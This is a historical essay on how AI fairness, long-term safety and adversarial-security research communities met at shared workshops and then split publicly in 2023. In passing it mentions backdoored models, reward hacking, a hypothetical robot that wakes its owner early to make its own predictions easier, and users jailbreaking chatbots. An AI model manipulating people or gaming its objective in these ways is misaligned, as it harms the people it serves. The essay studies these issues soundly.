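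Another workshop, SafeAI, took place in the same Honolulu hotel on 27 January 2019, the first full day of AIES. Its organisers were Huáscar Espinoza of the French research agency CEA, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They said they wanted to "bridge short-term with long-term issues". The 18 topics they suggested covered four of the five problems that Amodei and his co-authors had described in 2016, as well as artificial general intelligence, industrial safety and legal liability, but not discrimination.

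SafeAI had separate sessions on general-intelligence safety and adversarial machine learning. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reported 22 papers and repeated word for word its phrase about embedding safety in the wider field. A team from IBM won the best-paper award for a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in a model through its training data.

AIES and SafeAI overlapped, so anyone who wanted to hear both the fairness papers at AIES and the alignment papers at SafeAI had to move between rooms. Eckersley contributed to both events. He gave SafeAI's invited talk, on why a generally intelligent machine should not have a single formula for what it values, and co-wrote a paper on the AIES programme for the following day.

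The SafeAI organisers ran the workshop again in New York in February 2020, joined by Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and two others. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues told the audience in their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2020), that their community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". They also asked for restraint, since people with so many different perspectives could harshly criticise any paper for missing something.

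### SafeML, May 2019

The most deliberate attempt to connect all three groups was SafeML, a one-day workshop at the deep learning conference ICLR in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. Weller was again an organiser, alongside Krakovna and three others from DeepMind and one person each from Cambridge, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Krakovna said one of the main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety.

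The organisers sorted problems by the kind of work they required, so that each heading held both near-term and long-term ones:

| Heading | Meaning | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | defining what the system is for | reward hacking, side effects, learning people's preferences, fairness |
| Robustness | making it withstand disturbances | adapting to change, worst-case behaviour, verification, safe exploration |
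| Assurance | monitoring and controlling it | interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Fairness is in the first row with reward hacking. SafeML's call for papers included the question of how to keep historical prejudice and existing inequalities in the data out of systems for hiring, lending and criminal justice. This treats discrimination as a designer's failure to specify what the system should do, the same kind of failure that leads a robot vacuum cleaner to dump its dirt so it can collect it again. The comparison fits a bank that picks the wrong definition of a good customer, but it fits less well when the bank's managers know that their definition shuts people out and keep it because it is profitable.

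In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described fairness as a subject related to safety. Krakovna later classed it as part of "near-term safety", a term that fairness researchers had not chosen for themselves.

SafeML's 44 listed reviewers came from all three groups (Ian Goodfellow's name appears twice but is counted once). They included Barocas, Joshua Kroll and Nina Grgić-Hlača, who worked on fairness and accountability; Nicholas Carlini and Anish Athalye, who were known for breaking defences against adversarial examples; and Paul Christiano, Leike and Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had led the 2018 project on fairness without demographic data, was also a reviewer.

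The papers were far less balanced. Of the 35 that the workshop accepted, 14 were on adversarial examples, five on interpretability, five on long-term safety and only two on fairness. The other nine covered safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, verification and privacy. Krakovna explained that the accepted papers leaned toward adversarial examples because half of the near-term submissions were on that topic.

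SafeML had several fairness reviewers but almost no fairness papers, perhaps because fairness researchers had little reason to submit. The workshop took four-page abstracts and published no formal proceedings, while FAT* offered a reviewed publication and an audience that cared about fairness. Researchers on adversarial examples were often at ICLR anyway.

Fairness was also missing from the six talks, two under each heading. Both specification talks concerned long-term safety. Hadfield-Menell spoke about value alignment, and David Krueger presented a paper on systems that make their task easier by changing the people they serve. His example was a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. Hashimoto's speech recogniser could similarly change who used it, by driving away people whose speech it recognised poorly.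 The panel could usefully have discussed this resemblance, but Krakovna's report does not mention it.

The panel discussed what the areas had in common and mainly concluded that better interpretability, or ways to see how a model reaches its results, would help with every safety problem. It cautioned that some solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough to help with value alignment. A second panel, on priorities, asked for realistic threat models, better cybersecurity and mathematical definitions of fairness that drew more on social scientists. These requests were sensible, but each was addressed to a different group. About 100 people attended.

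### Comparing the committees

If the communities were converging, some of SafeML's reviewers should also have reviewed for the fairness researchers' conference. The author made the counts below by matching names on the published lists. The 2018 and 2019 figures cover programme committee members. The 2023 figures also include the area chairs, who oversee reviewing in one subject, and Berk Ustun, a programme co-chair according to Northwestern Engineering's *Examining Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Socio-Technical Systems* (2023).

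| | FAT* 2018 | FAT* 2019 | FAccT 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 46 | 121 | about 790 |
| Also among SafeML's 44 reviewers | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| As a share of SafeML's reviewers | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| As a share of the fairness list | 6.5% | 5% | about 1% |

The fairness conference grew, and its list became more than six times as long between 2019 and 2023. This growth mostly explains why the third row suggests that the two communities grew closer while the fourth suggests that they grew apart. A longer list will include more of any fixed set of 44 people, but they will make up a smaller share of it. Nine is a minimum, because the 2023 page omits the names of the general chairs.

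Six people who reviewed for SafeML were also on the reviewer list that ACM FAccT published for 2019: Barocas, Kroll, Ustun, Julius Adebayo, Kush Varshney and Muhammad Bilal Zafar. All six worked on fairness, accountability or interpretability. None of SafeML's alignment researchers was on the FAccT list, and neither were Carlini, Athalye or Goodfellow.

The comparison is limited because SafeML recruited its reviewers to represent several fields, so its list reflects whom the organisers knew more than how researchers in any field usually worked. FAT* also needed lawyers and social scientists, and had less use for reviewers who could judge a proof about a robot's reward function.

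By 2023, when the quarrel was public, people with ties to long-term safety research had also begun to join the fairness conference's committee. The ACM FAccT committee list for that year includes Milli, who had studied robots with off switches and helped run the last of the three Reliable Machine Learning workshops, Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic, David McCaffary of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Noemi Dreksler, a contractor for the Future of Humanity Institute. They were only a few of nearly 800 names, but the conference had not closed its committee to people from organisations that worked on long-term safety.

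### The 2020 workshop on broader impacts

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the wider effects of their research on society, and asked reviewers to report ethical problems. A workshop on 12 December addressed the questions this raised. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) lists the workshop's organisers as Carolyn Ashurst, Rosie Campbell, Raji, Barocas and Russell.

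This was a more equal partnership than SafeML. Barocas came from fairness research and Russell from long-term safety. Ashurst was at the Future of Humanity Institute, where she worked with Prunkl, Leike and others on *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), a study of the new rule. Campbell worked for the Partnership on AI, which co-hosted the event. None of the five obviously represented security research.

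The subject had also changed, from finding technical problems in common to what researchers owe people whom their work might harm. Both groups could want an answer to that question without agreeing on which harms were most serious. Campbell (2021), in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, wrote that the organisers gave most of the day to panels because the topic needed the community to take part. The panels covered impact statements, norms for publishing risky work, and the harms of AI. The panel on harms had six speakers, including Raji and Jacob Metcalf, who was on the FAccT committee in 2023 as a researcher at Data & Society.

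### A few organisers

The same people turn up at one event after another:

| | Reliable ML | AIES | SafeML | FAT*/FAccT | Broader impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weller | organiser, all three | author, 2018 | organiser | committee, 2018; track chair, 2019 | |
| Steinhardt | organiser, all three | | reviewer | | |
| Hadfield-Menell | organiser, last two | committee, 2019 | speaker | | |
| Milli | organiser, 2017 | | reviewer | committee, 2023 | |
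| Barocas | | committee, 2019 | reviewer | general chair, 2018; committee, 2018, 2019 and 2023 | organiser |
| Russell | author, 2016 | committee, 2018 and 2019 | | | organiser |
| Krakovna | | committee, 2018 | organiser | | |

Weller had the widest connections and was the only SafeML organiser who also appeared on the FAT* lists for 2018 and 2019. Without him, the two events would have shared reviewers but no organiser. Steinhardt connected long-term safety with security, as he also organised a workshop on security in machine learning at NeurIPS in 2018 with Nicolas Papernot, Matt Fredrikson and others. Fredrikson joined the FAT* committee the next year, which gave security and fairness researchers a connection that did not involve long-term safety researchers.

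Shared workshops always depend on a few energetic people, so the table does not prove that the convergence was shallow. How other researchers responded to the organisers' invitations is a better test of its depth. Security researchers took part, to judge by the 14 papers on adversarial examples at SafeML. Fairness researchers mostly agreed to review but sent their own papers elsewhere. AIES attracted papers on both fairness and alignment, but usually put them in separate sessions.

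The best evidence that ideas crossed over comes from people who worked on both subjects. McKane Andrus co-wrote two papers at AIES in 2019. One, with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, was about what AI systems could learn from rules that serve no obvious purpose. The other, with Thomas Gilbert, was about a just theory of measurement, and was scheduled for the next day in the same session as Raji and Buolamwini's audit.

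## When and how did fairness and long-term safety researchers separate?

From 2018 to 2022, fairness and long-term safety researchers built separate places to publish and talk, while Weller, Krakovna and a few others organised joint workshops. The two groups argued little in public during this first phase of the separation. Most of their public quarrel took place in 2023, although a dispute inside Google in December 2020 helped lead to it.

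### A conference for fairness researchers

The first FAT* conference took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, three weeks after the first AIES. The organisers expected more than 450 people, according to a press release on the ACM FAccT website. They accepted 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, and the keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney and the law professor Deborah Hellman. One best-paper award went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fair, and another to a case study of a model that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about child abuse.

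FAT/ML had been a one-day workshop at machine-learning conferences. Once fairness researchers had their own conference, they no longer had to persuade machine-learning reviewers that discrimination was part of machine learning. A lawyer or sociologist could submit a paper to a committee that included people from the same discipline. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT straight after the 2020 meeting.

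The conference's subject matter also widened. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers the conference published from 2018 to 2021. It labelled 61.3% as science or engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law, with some papers under more than one label. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, and most of those dealt with different outcomes for different groups. But the share of work on law, social science and ethics grew over the four years, as did the share on accountability.

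Laufer and colleagues also had a category called "long-term impact", which covered 17% of the papers. Its most common subject was trust and disinformation, so it had little to do with Bostrom's concerns. When they asked people connected with the conference which values it should take up, "safety" was among the answers. But only 60 of the 918 people they wrote to responded, and some may have meant ordinary product safety, so the survey is weak evidence that people wanted to bring long-term safety into the conference.

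### A website for alignment researchers

Long-term safety researchers chose a website over a conference. The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, after a trial version in July, and replaced a smaller site from about 2015. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) gives making it easier for new people to start technical research on alignment as one of the main goals. The founders thought that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could give researchers faster and fuller criticism.

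At its launch the forum had between 50 and 100 members, mostly from organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, and the founders expected membership to grow slowly. Anyone else could comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where every forum post also appeared. The founders also asked invitees what they wanted to read. The 34 who answered rated new theoretical work on alignment 4.4 out of 5 on average, and interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment 2.2.

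The forum's founders described their first priority as "obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence", in a passage that the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* reproduces. A group that agreed on this could save a lot of time by not arguing for it, but this left outsiders with little reason to join. A law professor who wanted to dispute the priority could have posted a comment on LessWrong, but that would not have counted towards promotion the way a reviewed paper at FAT* did.

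Jobs at AI companies drew some long-term safety researchers away from fairness researchers. DeepMind and OpenAI already employed some of them when Dario Amodei, first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. Researchers at these companies could study the largest models directly, but they worked for the firms building them.

### The ML Safety workshop of 2022

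In 2022, long-term safety researchers organised another workshop at NeurIPS. In the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, they described it as the first they knew of at a leading machine-learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks", meaning risks to humanity's existence. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk from AI. To win the second kind, researchers had to engage with existing arguments about such risks or with strategies for reducing them.

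The organisers divided the field into four areas:

- robustness, or resisting attackers;
- monitoring, which included interpretability and the detection of hidden backdoors;
- alignment, or building models that pursue human values that are hard to specify;
- systemic safety, which included using machine learning for cyberdefence and to improve people's reasoning.

SafeML's similar scheme had included fairness, but the 2022 announcement did not mention fairness. It still covered security, with attackers in the first area and backdoors in the second.

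"Concrete Problems", which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, had deliberately left out extreme scenarios. Six years later, the workshop's organisers used the prizes to pay machine-learning researchers to discuss them. This probably helped persuade some researchers to take extinction seriously, but it made the workshop less suited to someone who studied credit scoring.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

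The first public dispute of the period was between fairness researchers and a company. In 2020, Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was already well known for a paper she wrote with Joy Buolamwini for the first FAT* conference. The two found that commercial programs for guessing sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

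In autumn 2020, Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. In November, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google employees. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would work out a date for leaving if Google could not meet them. On 2 December, Google refused the conditions and told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company's diversity efforts.

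Gebru said that Google had fired her and that she had not resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company required two weeks for internal review and that the researchers had sent the paper a day before its deadline. He also said they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. The two sides largely agree about the order of events, but they disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave was a resignation and whether Google's objections to the paper were scientific or commercial.

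In February 2021, Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been looking through her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference, although Google had helped fund the first. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she left Google.

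The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021 as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. They warned that:

- training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit from the models;
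- text collected from the internet over-represents dominant views, and the collections had become too large for anyone to document properly;
- readers find meaning in fluent text even when nobody meant anything by it, which makes the models useful for spreading falsehoods.

They recommended that researchers weigh these costs before building a model and choose and document its training data carefully.

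All of this made many fairness researchers more suspicious of the companies that funded and employed people in their field, though none of it was an attack on long-term safety research. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) wrote of "unease" among colleagues about "corporate entanglement at FAccT". They wanted the conference to require fuller disclosure of interests, as medical research does, and to acknowledge that its work was political. Meanwhile, long-term safety researchers were taking jobs at the companies building large language models. Fairness researchers who had come to see those companies as the problem could easily see the companies' safety teams as part of it.

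### The pause letter and the reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during that year's NeurIPS. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had promised large sums to long-term safety, had collapsed earlier that month. Within a few months, journalists and governments wanted to know what researchers thought about the dangers of AI, and disagreements that had mattered mainly to specialists had a much larger audience.

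The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also proposed new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, a way to mark and trace synthetic media, and public funding for technical safety research.

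Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the open letter on 29 March. By 5 May there were 27,565, and the Future of Life Institute now gives a total of 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the early figures included some fake signatures, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify new names.

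Many prominent signatories had helped run earlier joint events. Russell, Krakovna and Price had worked on the first AIES, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo had organised SafeAI. The signatories also included people who worked on issues other than extinction risk, such as Gillian Hadfield, who had chaired a session on algorithmic fairness at AIES in 2019, and Marc Rotenberg, who ran a group that campaigned on AI and digital rights.

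The letter cited 12 works for its first claim, that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". They included books by Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark, a paper from AIES and "Stochastic Parrots". The list was alphabetical, so it began with the names of the four fairness researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", none of whom had signed the letter.

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including marking synthetic media, and pointed out that they had made the same ones in 2021. But they wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, and they objected to talk of imagined "powerful digital minds". They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training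 data and take responsibility for what their products did. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

The two texts agreed more on policy than on what the problem was. Both called for disclosure, outside scrutiny and legal responsibility. But the letter warned about minds that "not even their creators" could control. Gebru and her co-authors thought this way of talking understated the creators' responsibility, because people and companies decide what to build, whose work to use and where to sell the result. They also had reason to feel overlooked. The letter's signatories asked whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda, take everyone's jobs or replace humanity, but did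 not mention discrimination. They wanted AI systems to become more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", a list that did not include "fair".

*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) says the exchange "brought broader attention to tensions between two overlapping communities". This wording seems right because it implies that the tensions already existed. Six weeks after the exchange, when Geoffrey Hinton had begun warning publicly about advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar complaint. They urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on problems that experts had been describing for years.

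### The extinction statement and FAccT's statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it proposed no policy. In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

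Goudarzi (2023) reported that the statement had more than 350 signatories on the day it was released. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also named Ian Goodfellow, who gave the best-known early explanation of adversarial examples, and Dawn Song, whom it called the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the "immediate" risks that people were already grappling with, and the center called it crucial to address harms that AI was already causing. The one-sentence statement itself did not mention these present harms.

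Some signatories had backgrounds in ethics. Marian Croak ran Google's centre for responsible AI, a job the company had given her in the months after Gebru left. Gillian Hadfield signed again, and so did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Edinburgh who later helped measure the divide.

Fairness researchers published their own statement in June, during FAccT's annual meeting in Chicago. It had more than 150 signatories at release, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, and later more than 250, including Gebru, Buolamwini, Raji and Andrew Selbst. FAccT's executive committee and the other signatories pointed to inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people healthcare, and to language models that make manipulation worse. They argued that policymakers already had tools to deal with such harms and should "fully deploy them". They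 didn't criticise the two earlier letters or mention extinction, and they described their research as covering AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability".

At least five people signed both this statement and the pause letter: Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Roman Yampolskiy and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Kasirzadeh signed both this statement and the sentence about extinction. Some signatories had also taken part in the joint workshops. Critch and Tom Dietterich had organised the first Reliable Machine Learning workshop in 2016, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger had given the two talks on specification at SafeML.

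Judging by these names, more people crossed from long-term safety towards fairness than the other way. One likely reason is that long-term safety researchers could support the FAccT statement without giving up much, since someone who feared extinction could also want regulators to act against biased algorithms. It was harder for fairness researchers to sign a sentence that ranked extinction with nuclear war if they thought the comparison was false or helped the companies.

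### *Nature*'s editorial

*Nature* took a side in an editorial on 27 June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other people go unheard. It quoted Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, who said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The institute republished part of the editorial.

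Both reasons support the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on future catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms. But they concern the effects of talking about extinction and would not show that the risk was small, since a warning can be correct even if it benefits the people who give it.

Price and Matthew Connelly, the director of CSER, replied the next month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people could not worry about two kinds of risk at once. They also suggested that the two might be connected. For example, if addictive algorithms damage people's mental health, a society will cope less well with every other threat.

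Price and Connelly's main argument was that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and they offered this rate as a very crude upper limit on any acceptable risk to the human species from AI. They argued that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have shown that the danger was below such a limit.

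This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk altogether, and the editorial's phrase "fearmongering narratives" can be read as doing so. It is a weaker answer to Kak, who was asking who gets to advise governments. Price and Connelly advised institutions to listen to their experts, but fairness researchers were complaining that politicians had picked the wrong experts, or too few. Price and Connelly's point about worrying over two things also applies better to concern than to a minister's time or a research budget, where more for one subject may well mean less for another.

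That August, Alan Chan, who had signed the FAccT statement, argued for attention to both kinds of danger in a *Time* article with Jan Brauner. According to its headline, AI posed "doomsday risks," but this was no reason to ignore present harms (Brauner and Chan, 2023).

### The UK summit

The argument reached governments on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the government invited ministers, companies and a small number of researchers and campaigners. The choice of subject and guests mattered because ministers were discussing new public institutes for AI safety, which would need staff, money and a definition of safety.

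Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human-rights groups, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that it excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI and gave remote dangers too much weight compared with the harms those people already faced.

Some of the campaigners who did get in published a separate statement, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then pass new ones, with independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They also tried to influence the new institutes, writing that research meant to guide policy should be independent of industry. They argued that safety was more than a scientific problem to study in laboratories, because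 AI systems work inside institutions and relations of power, and that someone should also ask whether AI was the right tool for a task at all. Raji, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League signed, and so did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. The statement made it easier for these groups to sign together by describing action on present harms as groundwork for dealing with later ones.

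On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, spoke at the American embassy in London. She called for action on the full range of AI's dangers and asked whether a faulty algorithm that costs an older person their health cover is not "existential" for that person. She was applying long-term safety researchers' term for the gravest risks to the kind of harm that fairness researchers studied. She also announced an American AI safety institute, so she did not treat safety as a rival cause. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit likewise mentioned both bias and possible catastrophic harm.

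The Future of Life Institute had made a similar move a week earlier, on 25 October, when it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asking for three American policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats".

### Which date marks the separation?

Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 did not end cooperation between fairness and long-term safety researchers. Her dispute was with Google, and ten days after she left, Raji, Barocas and Russell held their workshop on the broader impacts of AI research. Her departure can look like the start of the separation because two of the people Google lost became leading critics of the pause letter. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought more listeners and more government interest, but it did not by itself give either group a new reason to disagree.

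The two groups had differed since before most of the shared workshops. In June 2016, four days after "Concrete Problems" appeared, Kate Crawford argued in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines was drawing attention from discrimination by existing ones. She and Ryan Calo made a related case in *Nature* that October. SafeML had few fairness papers, which is what one would expect if many fairness researchers had never regarded long-term safety as a neighbouring field. The events of 2023 therefore did more to make an old difference public than to break up a union. Still, some common ground was lost between 2019, when SafeML made room for fairness, and 2022, when the ML Safety workshop did not.

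The best date for the public separation is 31 March 2023, when Gebru and her co-authors replied to the pause letter, which had cited them as allies nine days earlier. Their reply made it hard to keep presenting the two groups as one movement, though people continued to sign statements from both. The separation in daily work began earlier. It can't be dated to a single day, but the best year is 2018, when fairness researchers gained a conference, alignment researchers gained a website, and a researcher in either group could build a reputation without convincing anyone in the other.

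## What became of the security researchers?

Accounts of the 2023 quarrel usually place security researchers on neither side. Since at least 2018, they had been arguing among themselves about whether the attacks they studied resembled anything a real attacker would do.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Most research on adversarial examples followed the rules of the 2013 paper by Szegedy and his co-authors, which let the attacker change a correctly classified image only slightly. By the summer of 2018, well over fifty papers had proposed defences under these rules. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that such papers mostly dealt with "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". The paper's five authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of work.

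They went through the attackers they could think of and asked what each one had to get right:

- Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can compose the rest of the message from scratch.
- A person whom a face-recognition system bars from a building has to look normal to the guards, but not like themselves.
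- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

Gilmer and his co-authors looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that people can't see, and found none. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker who wanted a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones.

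Gilmer and colleagues also distrusted the reported strength of defences. A researcher tests a defence by searching for the worst small change to an input, and a poor search makes the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had by then shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Some papers even found that a model held up better against an attacker who knew everything about it than against one who knew less. That can't be right, because the better-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge.

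The criticism did not apply to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where the attackers were real. It therefore concerned mainly the deep-learning half of the security group, rather than the computer-security half.

Hyrum Anderson, who worked on attacks against AI systems at Microsoft, counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. Yet almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a survey he cited said they were not equipped to protect their models (Anderson, 2021, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*).

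Anderson then joined a group that looked for real attackers. Many academic attacks compute a gradient to work out in which direction to change each part of the input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved computing a gradient. They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks.

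Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 estimated the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted the attacker's own labour. This matters because an attacker with a choice will take the route that requires the least money and labour. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their own expertise.

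The evidence is incomplete. Incident databases omit attacks that nobody noticed, and a page that fooled the phishing detector completely would not be among the pages it classified with low confidence. Apruzzese and his co-authors concluded "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that other people had described as real. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and some would not have got a real attacker what they wanted. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with how people use AI at work. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated a statement by Apruzzese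 and his co-authors that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it adds little to their case.

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon did not accept that the older research had been a mistake. In February 2023 he gave a talk on the previous five years of it. He had often heard that researchers should redefine robustness as the ability to handle the changes that practitioners care about. In response, he showed a picture of a pig that a network had labelled an airplane, and argued that a system that fails at such a basic task needs fixing whether or not anyone is attacking it.

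### The pull towards long-term safety

Long-term safety researchers had been making an argument close to Kolter's. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research programme with "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where long-tail risks are rare events with large effects. Researchers from both groups wrote it. Nicholas Carlini was best known for breaking defences, John Schulman worked at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt had organised workshops that joined the two subjects, and Dan Hendrycks later became director of the Center for AI Safety. The paper divided the field into four areas, from robustness to systemic safety, and the NeurIPS workshop on existential risk used the same four a year later.

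Hendrycks and his co-authors accepted much of the criticism from 2018. They advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on tiny changes, and pointed out that a malicious program doesn't have to resemble a harmless one as long as it gets past the detector. Gilmer and his co-authors had wanted researchers to begin with attackers who exist, but Hendrycks and his colleagues also wanted systems to survive events that nobody had seen before. Their example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. They suggested that a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do might also cope better with such accidents. If so, research on adversarial examples is worth doing even if no attacker ever uses gradients to create them.

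"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" shows, in its section on backdoors, how easily one group could take up the other's problem. It describes a face-recognition lock that works properly except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. A security researcher would see this as sabotage, while a long-term safety researcher would worry about any model that behaves well in nearly all circumstances and badly in a few, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. Some funders of long-term safety research also paid for work on adversarial robustness.

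Chatbots brought security and long-term safety closer still. Companies had trained them to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 it became clear that people could still get them to misbehave. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users were comparing notes on online forums. In the words of AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, "The real security game for LLMs [large language models] had finally begun." The AI Village is a group of machine-learning specialists who meet at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Its members had long complained that the threat models in academic papers did not fit the real world. Now there were thousands of attackers, and they had no reason to keep their changes to inputs too small to see. The training they were defeating was also the companies' attempt at alignment, so its failure was a problem for both security and long-term safety.

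### The pull towards fairness and privacy

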